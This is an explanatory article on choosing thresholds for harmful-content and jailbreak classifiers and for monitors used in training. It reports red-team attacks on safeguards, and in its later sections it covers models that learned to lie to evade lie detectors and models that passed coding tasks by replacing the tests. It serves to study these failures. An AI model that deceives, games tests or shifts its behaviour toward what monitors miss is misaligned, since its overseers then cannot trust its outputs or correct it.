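The theorem concerns expected F1, but developers choose thresholds on finite samples, where flagging almost nothing can score higher by chance than flagging everything. Take a million items, 100 of them harmful, and random scores. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.0002. If one harmful item is among the 500 with the highest scores, flagging only those gives 2/600, or 0.0033. Lipton and colleagues simulated this with a million items per run and 10,000 runs for each base rate. As the base rate fell, the threshold with the highest measured F1 shifted from flagging almost everything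 to flagging almost nothing.

### Youden's index

W. J. Youden proposed his index, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, for medical tests in 1950. Random flagging has equal detection and false-positive rates, so its index is zero regardless of how many items it flags. A classifier with reversed scores has a negative index. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign items left unflagged. It is a rescaled version of Youden's index and equals 50% for all random flagging.

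The index is therefore a good test of whether a classifier has learned anything, but a worse guide to the threshold, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. In the normal model, the index is highest at a threshold of *d*/2. For *d* = 3, that threshold is 1.5, which gives a detection rate of 93% and an FPR of 6.7%. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, the filter would catch 93 of them and raise about 66,800 false alarms. A threshold of 2.326 would catch 75 with about 10,000 false alarms, so lowering it to 1.5 adds roughly 3,100 false alarms for each of the 18 extra catches. For weaker classifiers, the FPR at *d*/2 is even higher, at 16% for *d* = 2 and 31% for *d* = 1.

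In *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, Smits (2010) explains why this happens. Catching one more harmful item raises Youden's index by one divided by the number of harmful items, while one more false alarm lowers it by one divided by the number of benign items. The two errors therefore count equally, as Youden wrote that they do, only if half of the items are harmful. At a base rate of 25%, one miss counts as much as three false alarms, and at 1 in 10,000 it counts as much as 9,999. Smits accepts the index for screening tests where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. By the same reasoning, it might suit the first stage of a cascade if the second stage could handle 6.7% of traffic, but it would not suit a filter that refuses requests outright. Medical researchers still use the index widely, although *Context-Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive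 Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* notes that it rarely matches clinical or research needs.

### Area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for random scores and below 0.5 for a ranking worse than chance.

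However, the area covers FPRs from 0 to 100%, and a company that can tolerate an FPR of 1% will use only the leftmost hundredth of the curve, which contributes at most 0.01 to the area. In the toxicology example, every attack scores higher than all benign requests except the 2% from students, so the area is 0.98, but the filter catches no attacks at an FPR of 1%. The normal model with *d* = 3 has practically the same area and catches 75% of attacks at that FPR.

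Real classifiers show smaller gaps of the same kind. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) used vision-language models, which take both images and text, to classify content as safe or unsafe. On one benchmark, two sizes of the Qwen3-VL model had areas under the curve of 0.762 and 0.766. At an FPR of 1%, the smaller model caught 3.7% of unsafe items and the larger one 13.3%.

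The partial area under the curve deals with this by counting only the area to the left of a chosen FPR limit. Dividing that area by the limit gives the average detection rate over that range. With a limit of 1%, the toxicology filter gets 0%, the normal model with *d* = 3 gets about 63%, and random flagging gets 0.5%. The choice of limit can change the result greatly. With a limit of 5%, the toxicology filter would get 60%, because its curve jumps from 0 to 100% at an FPR of 2%. Like the full area, the partial area describes only the scores, so a classifier with an excellent partial area still catches nothing if someone sets its threshold above every score.

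### Choosing a prompt by probability loss

Developers often choose between versions of a classifier by the quality of their probabilities. The usual measure is log loss (negative log-likelihood), the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. An answer of 50% has a loss of 0.69. A correct answer given with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.01, and a wrong one given with the same confidence has a loss of 4.6. Log loss uses both harmful and benign examples, so it might seem safe from the failures above.

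Weng and colleagues tested it on seven vision-language models. They wrote 15 prompts that asked for the same safety judgment in different words, each with "U" for unsafe or "S" for safe as the first token of the answer. The score was the model's probability of "U" divided by its combined probability of "U" and "S". Using the 8,109 training examples of UnsafeBench, a public set of safe and unsafe images, they picked the prompt with the lowest log loss for each model. They also tried picking the prompt with the highest detection rate at an FPR of at most 5%, and averaging the scores from all 15 prompts. In each case they set the threshold on the training examples to catch as many unsafe images as possible while keeping the FPR within 5%, then measured the detection rate and FPR on 2,037 test examples.

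| How the score was chosen | FPR, average of seven models | Detection rate, average of seven models | Detection rate, Qwen3-VL-8B | Detection rate, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with lowest log loss | 5.4% | 17.2% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Prompt with highest detection at the target | 5.9% | 30.7% | 33.7% | 34.9% |
| Average of all 15 prompts | 6.0% | 29.7% | 31.0% | 33.1% |

The same prompt had the lowest log loss for both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma, but it ranked items worse than chance. Its areas under the ROC curve on the training examples were 0.432 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.366 for Gemma, while the median prompt reached 0.757 and 0.772. With this prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the wrong answer 59% of the time, against 31% with a typical prompt. But only 29% of its wrong answers had more than 90% confidence, against 71% with a typical prompt. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so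 this prompt had a lower loss than prompts that usually led to the right answer.

Answering 50% for every item would have given an even lower loss, 0.69, compared with the winning prompt's training loss of 1.27 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 1.76 for Gemma. Across the seven models and two benchmarks, even the best single prompt did worse than this constant answer in 8 of 14 cases.

Correcting the probabilities solved the problem for these two models. Weng and colleagues fitted a correction to each prompt's scores to reduce overconfidence before comparing the losses. The selected prompts then had training areas of 0.779 and 0.785, which no other prompt for those models exceeded. The researchers caution that two bad selections don't show how log loss behaves with other models or prompts. For the other five models, the prompt with the lowest uncorrected loss ranked UnsafeBench items better than chance,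 but averaging all 15 prompts caught about 6 percentage points more.

The same thresholds gave a much higher FPR on a second benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench. The FPR averaged 17.4% both for the averaged score and for the prompts with the lowest log loss, and the detection rates were 40.7% and 28.9%, respectively.

### Calibration and coverage

A useless classifier can also be perfectly calibrated. If 1% of items are harmful, a forecast of 1% for every item is calibrated, because 1% of the items with that forecast are harmful. But the forecast can't separate harmful items from benign ones, and a threshold on it flags either everything or nothing. As a control, Weng and colleagues included a forecast that gave every item a 40.3% chance of being unsafe, the share in the training data. On the UnsafeBench test examples, its average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 2.2 percentage points.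 The average of the 15 prompts had a gap of 10.9 points, even though it ranked items far better than chance.

Prediction sets can fail in a similar way. Some classifiers output a set of possible labels for each item, and developers require the set to contain the true label for a certain share of items, called the coverage, of say 90%. A program can reach this target without reading the items, by answering "harmful or benign" for a random 90% of them and giving an empty set for the rest. Its sets contain 1.8 labels on average, whereas a classifier that is right 90% of the time gets the same coverage with one label per item. Requiring small sets would rule out the random program, but not one that always answers "benign". When 1% of items are harmful, that program gets 99% coverage with one label per item, but it covers none of the harmful ones.

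## How much do real classifiers with similar false-positive rates differ?

Two studies from January 2026 measured both false positives and missed attacks in filters for commercial chatbots. In tests by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, three probes that each flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts missed 99%, 2% and 0% of long attacks. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set two systems to refuse the same share of benign conversations, and attackers got past one about twice as often as the other.

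### How Google DeepMind chose its thresholds

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect user requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model and give each prompt a single score. The task is hard because harmful requests resemble defensive security work, which is common and valuable, and to some extent they also resemble ordinary programming.

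The test set has nine kinds of prompt. Four are benign: ordinary short prompts, short security prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks, multi-turn conversations about security that never turn harmful, and long coding prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens. The other five are short attacks, long attacks, multi-turn attacks and two sets of jailbreaks. The researchers trained most probes only on short and multi-turn prompts, because adding long ones made training take 22 times as much compute. They chose the thresholds on a validation set that had only ordinary short benign prompts and short attacks. They also deliberately kept coding out of the benign validation prompts, although the ordinary benign prompts in the test set are all about coding.

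For each probe, they picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error on the validation data:

weighted error = Σ *wᵢ* × errorᵢ / Σ *wᵢ*

The weight *w* is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. They wanted the probes almost never to flag an ordinary prompt, but could accept an occasional flag on a hard negative. As the validation data had no hard negatives, the weight of 2 had no effect on the thresholds, and the formula reduces to

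(50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate) / 55

This rule counts both missed attacks and false positives, so it doesn't favor a useless filter the way a false-positive cap can. A filter that never flags anything has a weighted error of 5/55, or 9.1%, and any probe whose detection rate is more than ten times its FPR does better. Lowering the threshold reduces the weighted error as long as each extra percentage point of false positives comes with more than ten extra points of detected attacks.

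But the rule only saw short prompts. (An appendix lists validation counts for long prompts too, which contradicts the paper's own description of the splits. The results fit the description. One probe flagged 82% of long benign test prompts, and if such prompts had counted in validation with a weight of 50, never flagging anything would have had a lower weighted error.)

### Similar on short prompts, far apart on long ones

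The probes in the table differ mainly in how they combine information from separate tokens into one score. Gemini 2.5 Flash is itself one of the classifiers. It takes the prompt and instructions as input and outputs its classification directly, so it has no threshold to adjust.

| Classifier | Ordinary short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
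|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

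On short prompts, the first three probes perform similarly. Their false-positive rates are within 0.11 percentage points of each other, and they miss between 9.5% and 13.7% of attacks. Applying the validation formula to these test results gives weighted errors of 2.2%, 2.0% and 1.9%, with the MultiMax probe slightly ahead.

The mean linear probe and the MultiMax probe behave very differently on long prompts. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the mean linear probe caught two. The MultiMax probe caught all of them, but it also flagged 667 of the 812 long benign prompts. An operator who had checked only short prompts could have deployed either one, and ended up with a filter that misses nearly all long attacks or one that blocks most long coding requests.

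Both failures come from the way the probes combine token scores. The mean linear probe averages over all tokens, so a harmful request of 1,000 tokens inside a prompt of 900,000 accounts for only about a thousandth of the score. The MultiMax probe has 20 heads that each score every token differently, and it adds up the highest score from each head. A longer prompt creates more chances for a high score to occur by accident. If each benign token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a flag, a benign prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of being flagged, and one of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance.

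The moving-average probe is trained in the same way as the mean linear probe, but when used it takes the highest value that a moving average reaches anywhere in the prompt. This change alone accounts for most of the difference between missing 99% of long attacks and missing 2%. It also raises the share of harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged from 8% to 75%, an increase that the FPR on ordinary prompts doesn't measure.

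The attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, but the probe missed 88% of long attacks and Flash missed 6%. The probe takes a weighted average over the tokens, with weights that depend on their content. Its design can handle long attacks, since adding long prompts to the training data cut its misses on them to 1.34%. The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, comes close to that rate without training on long prompts. It takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest.

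### Was the threshold or the score at fault?

The main results give only one threshold for each probe, which isn't enough to tell a bad score from a badly placed threshold. At its threshold, the mean linear probe flagged 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of long benign prompts, hardly better than random flagging. Its scores may not distinguish long attacks from long benign prompts. Or averaging may push the scores of all long prompts below a threshold meant for short ones, in which case a separate threshold for long prompts might still catch many attacks. An ROC curve for long prompts alone would show which is true, but the paper doesn't include one.

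In an earlier version of their experiment, Kramár and colleagues weighted misses at 1 instead of 5, which favours higher thresholds. The 20-head MultiMax probe then flagged 23.4% of long benign prompts, compared with 82.1% in the main results, and still missed only 0.87% of long attacks. Its scores therefore separate most long attacks from most long benign prompts, and much of its failure in the main results came from the threshold. But at this higher threshold the probe did much worse on other attacks, missing 57% of existing jailbreaks instead of 8%.

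The mean linear probe didn't improve in the same way. With the lower weight on misses, it flagged only 0.06% of ordinary short prompts, but it missed every long attack, 93% of multi-turn attacks and 30% of short ones. Comparing the two versions doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the threshold, because the researchers also selected a new training run for each probe under each set of weights.

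They raised the weight on misses because the first version led to "extremely high false negative rates". They had also tried hard cutoffs on the false-positive rate, but found the resulting metric too confusing because it jumped whenever a probe crossed a cutoff.

The paper's overall test errors don't match its stated weights. For the mean linear probe, weights of 50, 5 and 2 give a test error of 12.3%, but the paper reports 6.18%, which is the result if misses have a weight of 2 instead of 5. The same substitution reproduces the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 20-head MultiMax probe. If the search for thresholds also used a weight of 2, lowering a threshold had to catch 25 more percentage points of attacks for each added percentage point of false positives, instead of ten, to reduce the overall error. The separate error rates in the table above are measurements, so they are valid whichever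 weight was used.

### A hundred training runs of the same probe

Training starts from random numbers, so the same design trained on the same data can produce different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times with different random seeds and kept the run with the lowest validation error. Its weighted error on the test data was lower than that of the run with the median validation error by a mean of 0.8 percentage points across designs, and a median of 0.3.

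The choice of design mattered more than the choice of seed. The median run of the mean linear probe had a test error of 6.4%, while the best designs had errors below 3%. The researchers therefore advise putting more effort into searching for a good design than into trying more seeds.

For some designs, though, test error varied a lot between runs, and validation was a poor guide to which runs were good. A 20-head version of the rolling attention probe with MultiMax scoring had a test error of 7.6% in its median run, 4.5% in the run the researchers selected using validation data, and 2.2% in the best of the 100 runs. For the moving-average linear probe, the selected run was slightly worse than the median, at 8.6% against 8.4%, and the best run had an error of 4.7%. The best run can be identified only with the test data, but the researchers suggest that a better mix of validation data might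 bring the selected run closer to it.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. Many different models fit the validation data but behave differently elsewhere. Comparing seeds doesn't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the score either, since each run has its own threshold.

### Two Anthropic systems with the same refusal rate

Cunningham and colleagues matched false positives more directly, by comparing two systems with thresholds that made each refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The older system has one classifier that reads only the user's prompt and a smaller one that reads only the model's reply. The newer system has a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. For this, the researchers took the type of classifier that the older system uses for prompts, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and let it read the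 reply as well, without special training. This made the new system about 50% more expensive to run.

To compare the classifiers, Anthropic paid red-teamers, people who look for weaknesses in a system, to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced detailed enough answers to more than five of the questions. An automated grader scored each answer against a list of key points, and an answer was detailed enough if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

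Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older system in 695,000 queries, or 0.01871 per thousand queries. In the exchange classifier they found 2 in 226,000, or 0.00885 per thousand. This is a different measure from the miss rate, because one vulnerability is a whole strategy that may have taken many failed queries to develop. It also depends on how skilled and persistent the red-teamers are.

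The twofold difference is based on only 15 vulnerabilities. If both systems were equally easy to beat and discoveries were independent, the exchange classifier would account for about 3.7 of the 15 on average, and for two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The older system also received three times as many queries. Dividing by the number of queries corrects for this only if discoveries grow in proportion to queries, which they might not if the easiest vulnerabilities are found first.

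The systems guarded different models too, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the older system and Claude Opus 4 in the newer one. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Their other measures also favour the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions and took 27 hours to find on average, by the red-teamers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

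Even if the difference is real, it applies to only one setting of each system. The older system has two thresholds, and the paper doesn't report how the allowed 0.1% of refusals was divided between them. Another division might have stopped more attacks at the same refusal rate. For their own two-classifier system, Sharma and colleagues had searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most known jailbreaks while staying under several limits on false positives.

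Two classifiers that refuse the same share of WildChat can also refuse different people. In another experiment, Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then tested them on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teaming. The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the larger one, which costs far more to run. But the researchers say the probe flagged more benign scientific requests, though they don't say how many more. Because WildChat covers all kinds of conversations, a filter could refuse many more chemistry students with hardly any effect on its overall refusal rate.

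### The cascade and its refusals in production

Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold in their two-stage cascade by a different kind of error. The first stage had to catch the vast majority of known attacks, and it passed about 10% of traffic to the second. The second stage can refuse requests, and its refusals had to stay at 0.1% of WildChat.

This keeps someone from tightening the first stage to save money without noticing the missed attacks. But the protection is limited by the collection of known attacks, so a new kind of attack could score low in the first stage and never reach the second.

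The cascade had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the exchange classifier, and it needed less than a fifth of the compute. But Anthropic had changed the red-teaming. It had replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and given participants practice questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made the red-teamers more effective, so the cascade may be more robust than the comparison suggests. Both stages also used newer models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the cascade or its thresholds.

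In the final system, a probe screens all traffic first, and in production it sent about 5.5% of that traffic to a separate classifier. For these exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. The table shows each system's refusal rate in production and its red-teaming results.

| System | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
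|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 |

All four classifiers refused less than 0.1% of production queries. The first two had the same target on WildChat, but the older system refused almost twice as much production traffic as the exchange classifier. Whether two classifiers have similar false-positive rates therefore depends on the traffic. The production figures also include any refusals of harmful requests, and they come from different periods.

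The older system had more refusals and more vulnerabilities than the exchange classifier. A different threshold on the same score can't explain that, because lowering a threshold increases refusals and catches at least as many attacks. Unless the difference in vulnerabilities is due to chance, the exchange classifier probably has better scores, or the older system combined its two classifiers badly. The last two rows don't allow the same inference. The final system refused more queries than the cascade and had fewer vulnerabilities per query, which could happen with equally good scores and a lower threshold. The difference in vulnerabilities could also easily be due to chance, because only one was found in the final system.

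Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons filter added to refusals. When the rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Sharma and colleagues' method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic, so the improvement on a comparable task may have been larger than the paper claims.

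Benign test data can also make a filter look better than it is in use. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of ordinary instructions. At those thresholds, one of their jailbreak detectors flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, depending on which language model the detector was applied to.

### Cases where the cause is clearer

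Some smaller studies make it easier to separate the effect of a classifier's threshold from the quality of its scores. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested several detectors on sessions in which AI agents used tools, some of which an attacker had tampered with. With the FPR limited to 5%, a fine-tuned Llama model caught 99.3% of 731 malicious sessions and a Qwen model without extra training caught 0.7%. But at its original threshold, Qwen caught 73.2%, about a hundred times as many, with an FPR of 7.3%. Its scores did help distinguish malicious sessions from benign ones, but it did poorly under the 5% limit because many sessions had tied scores. The study chose the cutoffs for the 5% limit on the same sessions it used to measure detection, so the rates may be somewhat different on new ones.

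*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) also found that the threshold was mainly at fault. It kept probes and their thresholds fixed while developers updated the language models the probes read. The area under the ROC curve changed little, so the probes still ranked prompts about as well as before, but the FPR at the old threshold shifted. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without retraining.

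Better scores can also help, though sometimes only modestly. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compared monitors for AI agents on 762 requests unlike those used to build them. With thresholds meant to keep the FPR within 5%, a monitor that used only observable features caught 62.3% of target events, and one that used the model's activations caught 70.7%. The activation monitor also had a lower FPR, 1.8% against 3.3%, so its advantage can't have come from a more lenient threshold. Both fell short of the study's preset requirement of 80% detection.

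An overall detection rate at a fixed FPR can still hide large differences between kinds of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks and reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, which controlled false positives better. At the new thresholds, some detectors caught only a small share of the attacks in certain families, even where the area under the ROC curve for that family was high. When they changed the reference examples that a detector compares prompts with, and reset its threshold each time, it sometimes caught more attacks from one family and fewer from others.

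## What happens when a detector set by its false-positive rate is used to train a model?

When a detector misses a bad answer during training, the miss changes the model, whereas a misuse filter that misses a harmful request lets it through without changing the model. Reinforcement learning gives a model a numerical reward for each answer and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. If developers subtract a penalty whenever a detector flags an answer, a bad answer that the detector misses keeps its full reward, and training makes similar answers more common. A detector that flags nothing meets any false-positive target but leaves the reward for bad behaviour unchanged.

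A false positive also has different consequences in training, where no user is waiting for the answer. It leads to an unnecessary review, a discarded example or an undeserved penalty.

### A lie detector that helps to label training data

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) measures how a lie detector's detection rate affects the trained model. Companies often train chatbots on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and a reviewer who doesn't know the facts may prefer an appealing lie. Experts would notice the lie but cost more. The study simulates a compromise in which a lie detector checks every answer and an expert reviews only the flagged ones.

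DolusChat, the dataset built for this, contains 65,000 invented situations. Each gives an AI assistant several facts, a user's question and two possible answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, a log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

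The detector is a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on about 5% of the examples. It ranks answers very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993. Cundy and Gleave then used it to label 58,500 other pairs. A fixed rule stood in for the human reviewers and gave each answer points:

- a truthful answer gets 1 point,
- a lie that the detector misses gets 2,
- a lie that the detector flags gets −1.

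A standard formula, e^(lie) / (e^(lie) + e^(truth)), converts the points into the chance that a reviewer prefers the lie. That chance is 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a flagged one. The paper reports 5% for a flagged lie, which would fit a gap of three points instead of two.

False positives only take up the expert's time. They don't change any points, because the expert sees that the flagged answer is true. The detector's threshold therefore affects what the model learns only through the detection rate, which the usual method for setting thresholds doesn't take into account.

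Cundy and Gleave first trained a reference model on the preferred answers, then continued with one of two algorithms. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs, so the model never writes answers of its own during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write eight answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model, trained on the preference labels, scores them. GRPO can thus discover well-rewarded answers that aren't in the dataset. It maximizes

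reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

In KL regularization, the KL divergence measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the reference model's, and a larger β keeps them closer.

### Which conditions gave honest models

Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Before any training, Llama gave deceptive answers to 22% of the questions. Three trained models, each tested on 100 prompts, show the range of outcomes:

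| Algorithm | Detection rate during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly as the detection rate fell. Below a detection rate of about 75%, the models lied in over 85% of their answers, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of these lies. Other passages in the paper give the turning point as about 70% or 60%. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates.

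The strength of regularization, β, mattered most when detection was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 68%, GRPO models with β below 0.05 gave undetected deceptive answers about 90% of the time, while deception fell towards zero as β increased. At a detection rate of about 91%, β made much less difference. It made no significant difference to DPO, whose models gave deceptive answers less than 10% of the time at a similar detection rate. Relying on a large β requires an honest reference model, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models are using smaller and smaller values.

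The 68% and 91% detection rates came from the same detector with false-positive targets of 0.1% and 1%. Someone comparing only false positives would prefer the 0.1% setting, where the model's honesty depended on strong regularization. Across 58,500 truthful answers, the 1% setting would waste about 530 more expert reviews. The experts would also review about 13,500 more lies, which the detector is meant to catch.

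Some of the damage came from the threshold rather than the scores. Many lies from the GRPO model trained at 57% detection scored below the threshold used in training but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold could still catch them, but it would also produce more false positives.

### Why false positives couldn't select the detection rate

Cundy and Gleave set their thresholds on 325 validation examples. Even at a threshold that produced no false positives on those examples, the detector caught 50% to 60% of lies. One false positive among 325 truthful answers is a rate of 0.3%, so the validation set is too small to distinguish a target of 0.1% from a target of zero. On the much larger preference dataset, a detection rate of 50% corresponded to a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. They conclude that they would need thousands of validation examples to choose among detection rates below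 50%.

Every threshold above the highest-scoring truthful answer has a measured FPR of zero, whether it catches 55% of lies, 20% or none. A developer who picks the lowest of these thresholds catches 50% to 60% of lies, and GRPO models trained with detection in that range mostly learned to lie. Raising the threshold a little further, as a margin against false alarms, catches fewer lies, while the FPR measured in validation stays at zero. With a weaker detector, even the lowest threshold with no false positives might catch almost no lies.

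In principle, labelled lies solve this problem, because sorting their scores shows what share of them any threshold would catch. Each of Cundy and Gleave's validation pairs included a labelled lie.

### The break-even detection rate

A small calculation shows how good a detector has to be before honesty pays. It is only an illustration, and uses the study's point values. Suppose the detector catches every lie with the same probability *t*. A lie then earns 2 points with probability 1 − *t* and −1 with probability *t*, so its average reward is

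2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

Honesty always earns 1 point, while lying earns 2 − 3*t* points on average, where *t* is the detection rate. Honesty is therefore the better policy when *t* is above one third. Lying earns an average of 1.7 points at a detection rate of 10% and −0.4 at 80%.

If a missed lie scores *g* points more than honesty and a caught lie scores *c* points less, the break-even detection rate is *g* / (*g* + *c*). Here *g* is 1 and *c* is 2, so the rate is one third. If a caught lie lost only half a point, the detector would have to catch 67% of lies, and if it lost nine points, 10% would be enough. A large penalty can therefore make lying score worse than honesty on average even with a mediocre detector, but no penalty can do so if the detector never flags anything.

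The GRPO models turned deceptive at about twice the break-even detection rate. At 57% detection, the average lie in the dataset earned only 0.29 points, so honesty should have earned much more, yet the model trained at that rate lied in 93% of its answers. The break-even calculation assumes that the detector misses lies at random, but a model in training can shift towards the kinds of lies that the detector misses. Whether honesty earns more depends on the detection rate for the lies the model ends up telling, which can be far lower than the rate on validation data. Exceeding the break-even rate is therefore necessary for honesty to earn more, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will be honest.

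A high detection rate may have helped partly because it left the reward model fewer missed lies from which to learn what separates a rewarded lie from a punished one. At 91% detection, about 5,300 of the 58,500 lies in the preference data went undetected, compared with about 25,000 at 57%. When Cundy and Gleave used a reward model that learned the point values directly, honesty required a detection rate above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the usual reward model. They doubt that this explanation accounts for the whole effect, but the result suggests that a model that learns more efficiently may need a better detector.

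False positives affect the rewards when nobody reviews the flags. In another version of the experiment, every flagged answer got a reward of −1, even if it was true. With an FPR of *f*, an honest answer gets an average reward of 1 − 2*f*, and the break-even detection rate becomes (1 + 2*f*)/3. This is 34% at an FPR of 1% and 60% at an FPR of 40%. In preliminary runs, this version produced mostly honest models at detection rates of 80% to 90%, but deception increased again above 90%, where false positives became common.

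### Later work on detection rates

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tests the same method on two model families and a much wider range of model sizes. It also finds that high detection rates can produce honest models, that lower rates increase deception, and that KL regularization matters. But deception rises less steeply as the detection rate falls. The most likely causes are a different way of controlling the KL divergence and a reward model trained for half as long. The exact turning point of about 70% therefore probably doesn't carry over to other training set-ups.

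In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied cheating instead of lying. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems that it could either solve or pass by replacing the tests. The model got 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that compiled, and lost 3 points if a probe flagged its answer. Their probe was trained on examples of deception unrelated to programming, and they set its threshold on similar examples.

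The first three columns below give the target and measured rates. The last two come from the same kind of break-even calculation. Here it assumes that honest attempts always compile and succeed 35% of the time, the success rate Wong and colleagues use in one of their own calculations.

| Target FPR | FPR on programming answers | Detection rate | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for an honest attempt |
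|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 3.11 | 1.53 |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.86 | 0.36 |

Cheating earns more reward than honesty in every row, but its advantage shrinks from about 1.6 points to 0.5. With these rewards, honesty earns more only if the detection rate minus the FPR, which is Youden's index, exceeds the share of honest attempts that fail, here 65%. The 1% threshold comes closest to its false-positive target and is the furthest from meeting this condition. Doubling the penalty would lower the required index to 32.5%. Honesty would then earn more at the 5% threshold, where the index is 41%, but not at the 1% threshold, where it is 12%.

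The training results are broadly consistent with this calculation. Most runs with the 5% threshold ended in cheating, and light penalties or low detection rates didn't reduce it at all. In those runs the model took up cheating without first learning to avoid the detector, because the penalties were too small or too rare to matter. Higher detection rates and larger penalties suppressed cheating better, but when the penalty grew in proportion to the probe's score and had double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that made no real attempt at the problem.

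Wong and colleagues also tested the assumption that misses are random. They simulated detectors by flipping correct labels at random, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these did as well as or better than real detectors that were at least as accurate before training. In a separate biography-writing task, a probe that caught 68% of bad answers in earlier data caught only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

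They recommend a high detection rate even if the false-positive rate (FPR) is high. For a medical advice task, they lowered a probe's threshold, which raised detection from 18% to 75% and the FPR from 10% to 48%. They also used easier questions and dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. Together, the changes cut the rate at which the model agreed with patients' wrong diagnoses by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without a reward for agreeing. Accuracy fell by about 1 point. An FPR of 48% would make a public chatbot unusable, but here it meant that training ignored many good answers.

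*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses classifiers that miss a certain kind of cheating. When the researchers penalized only the cheating that the classifier flagged, the models ended up with a high rate of the kind it missed. If that kind made up 5% of cheating before training, a detector that caught all the rest would have a detection rate of 95%, well above the level that produced honest models in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

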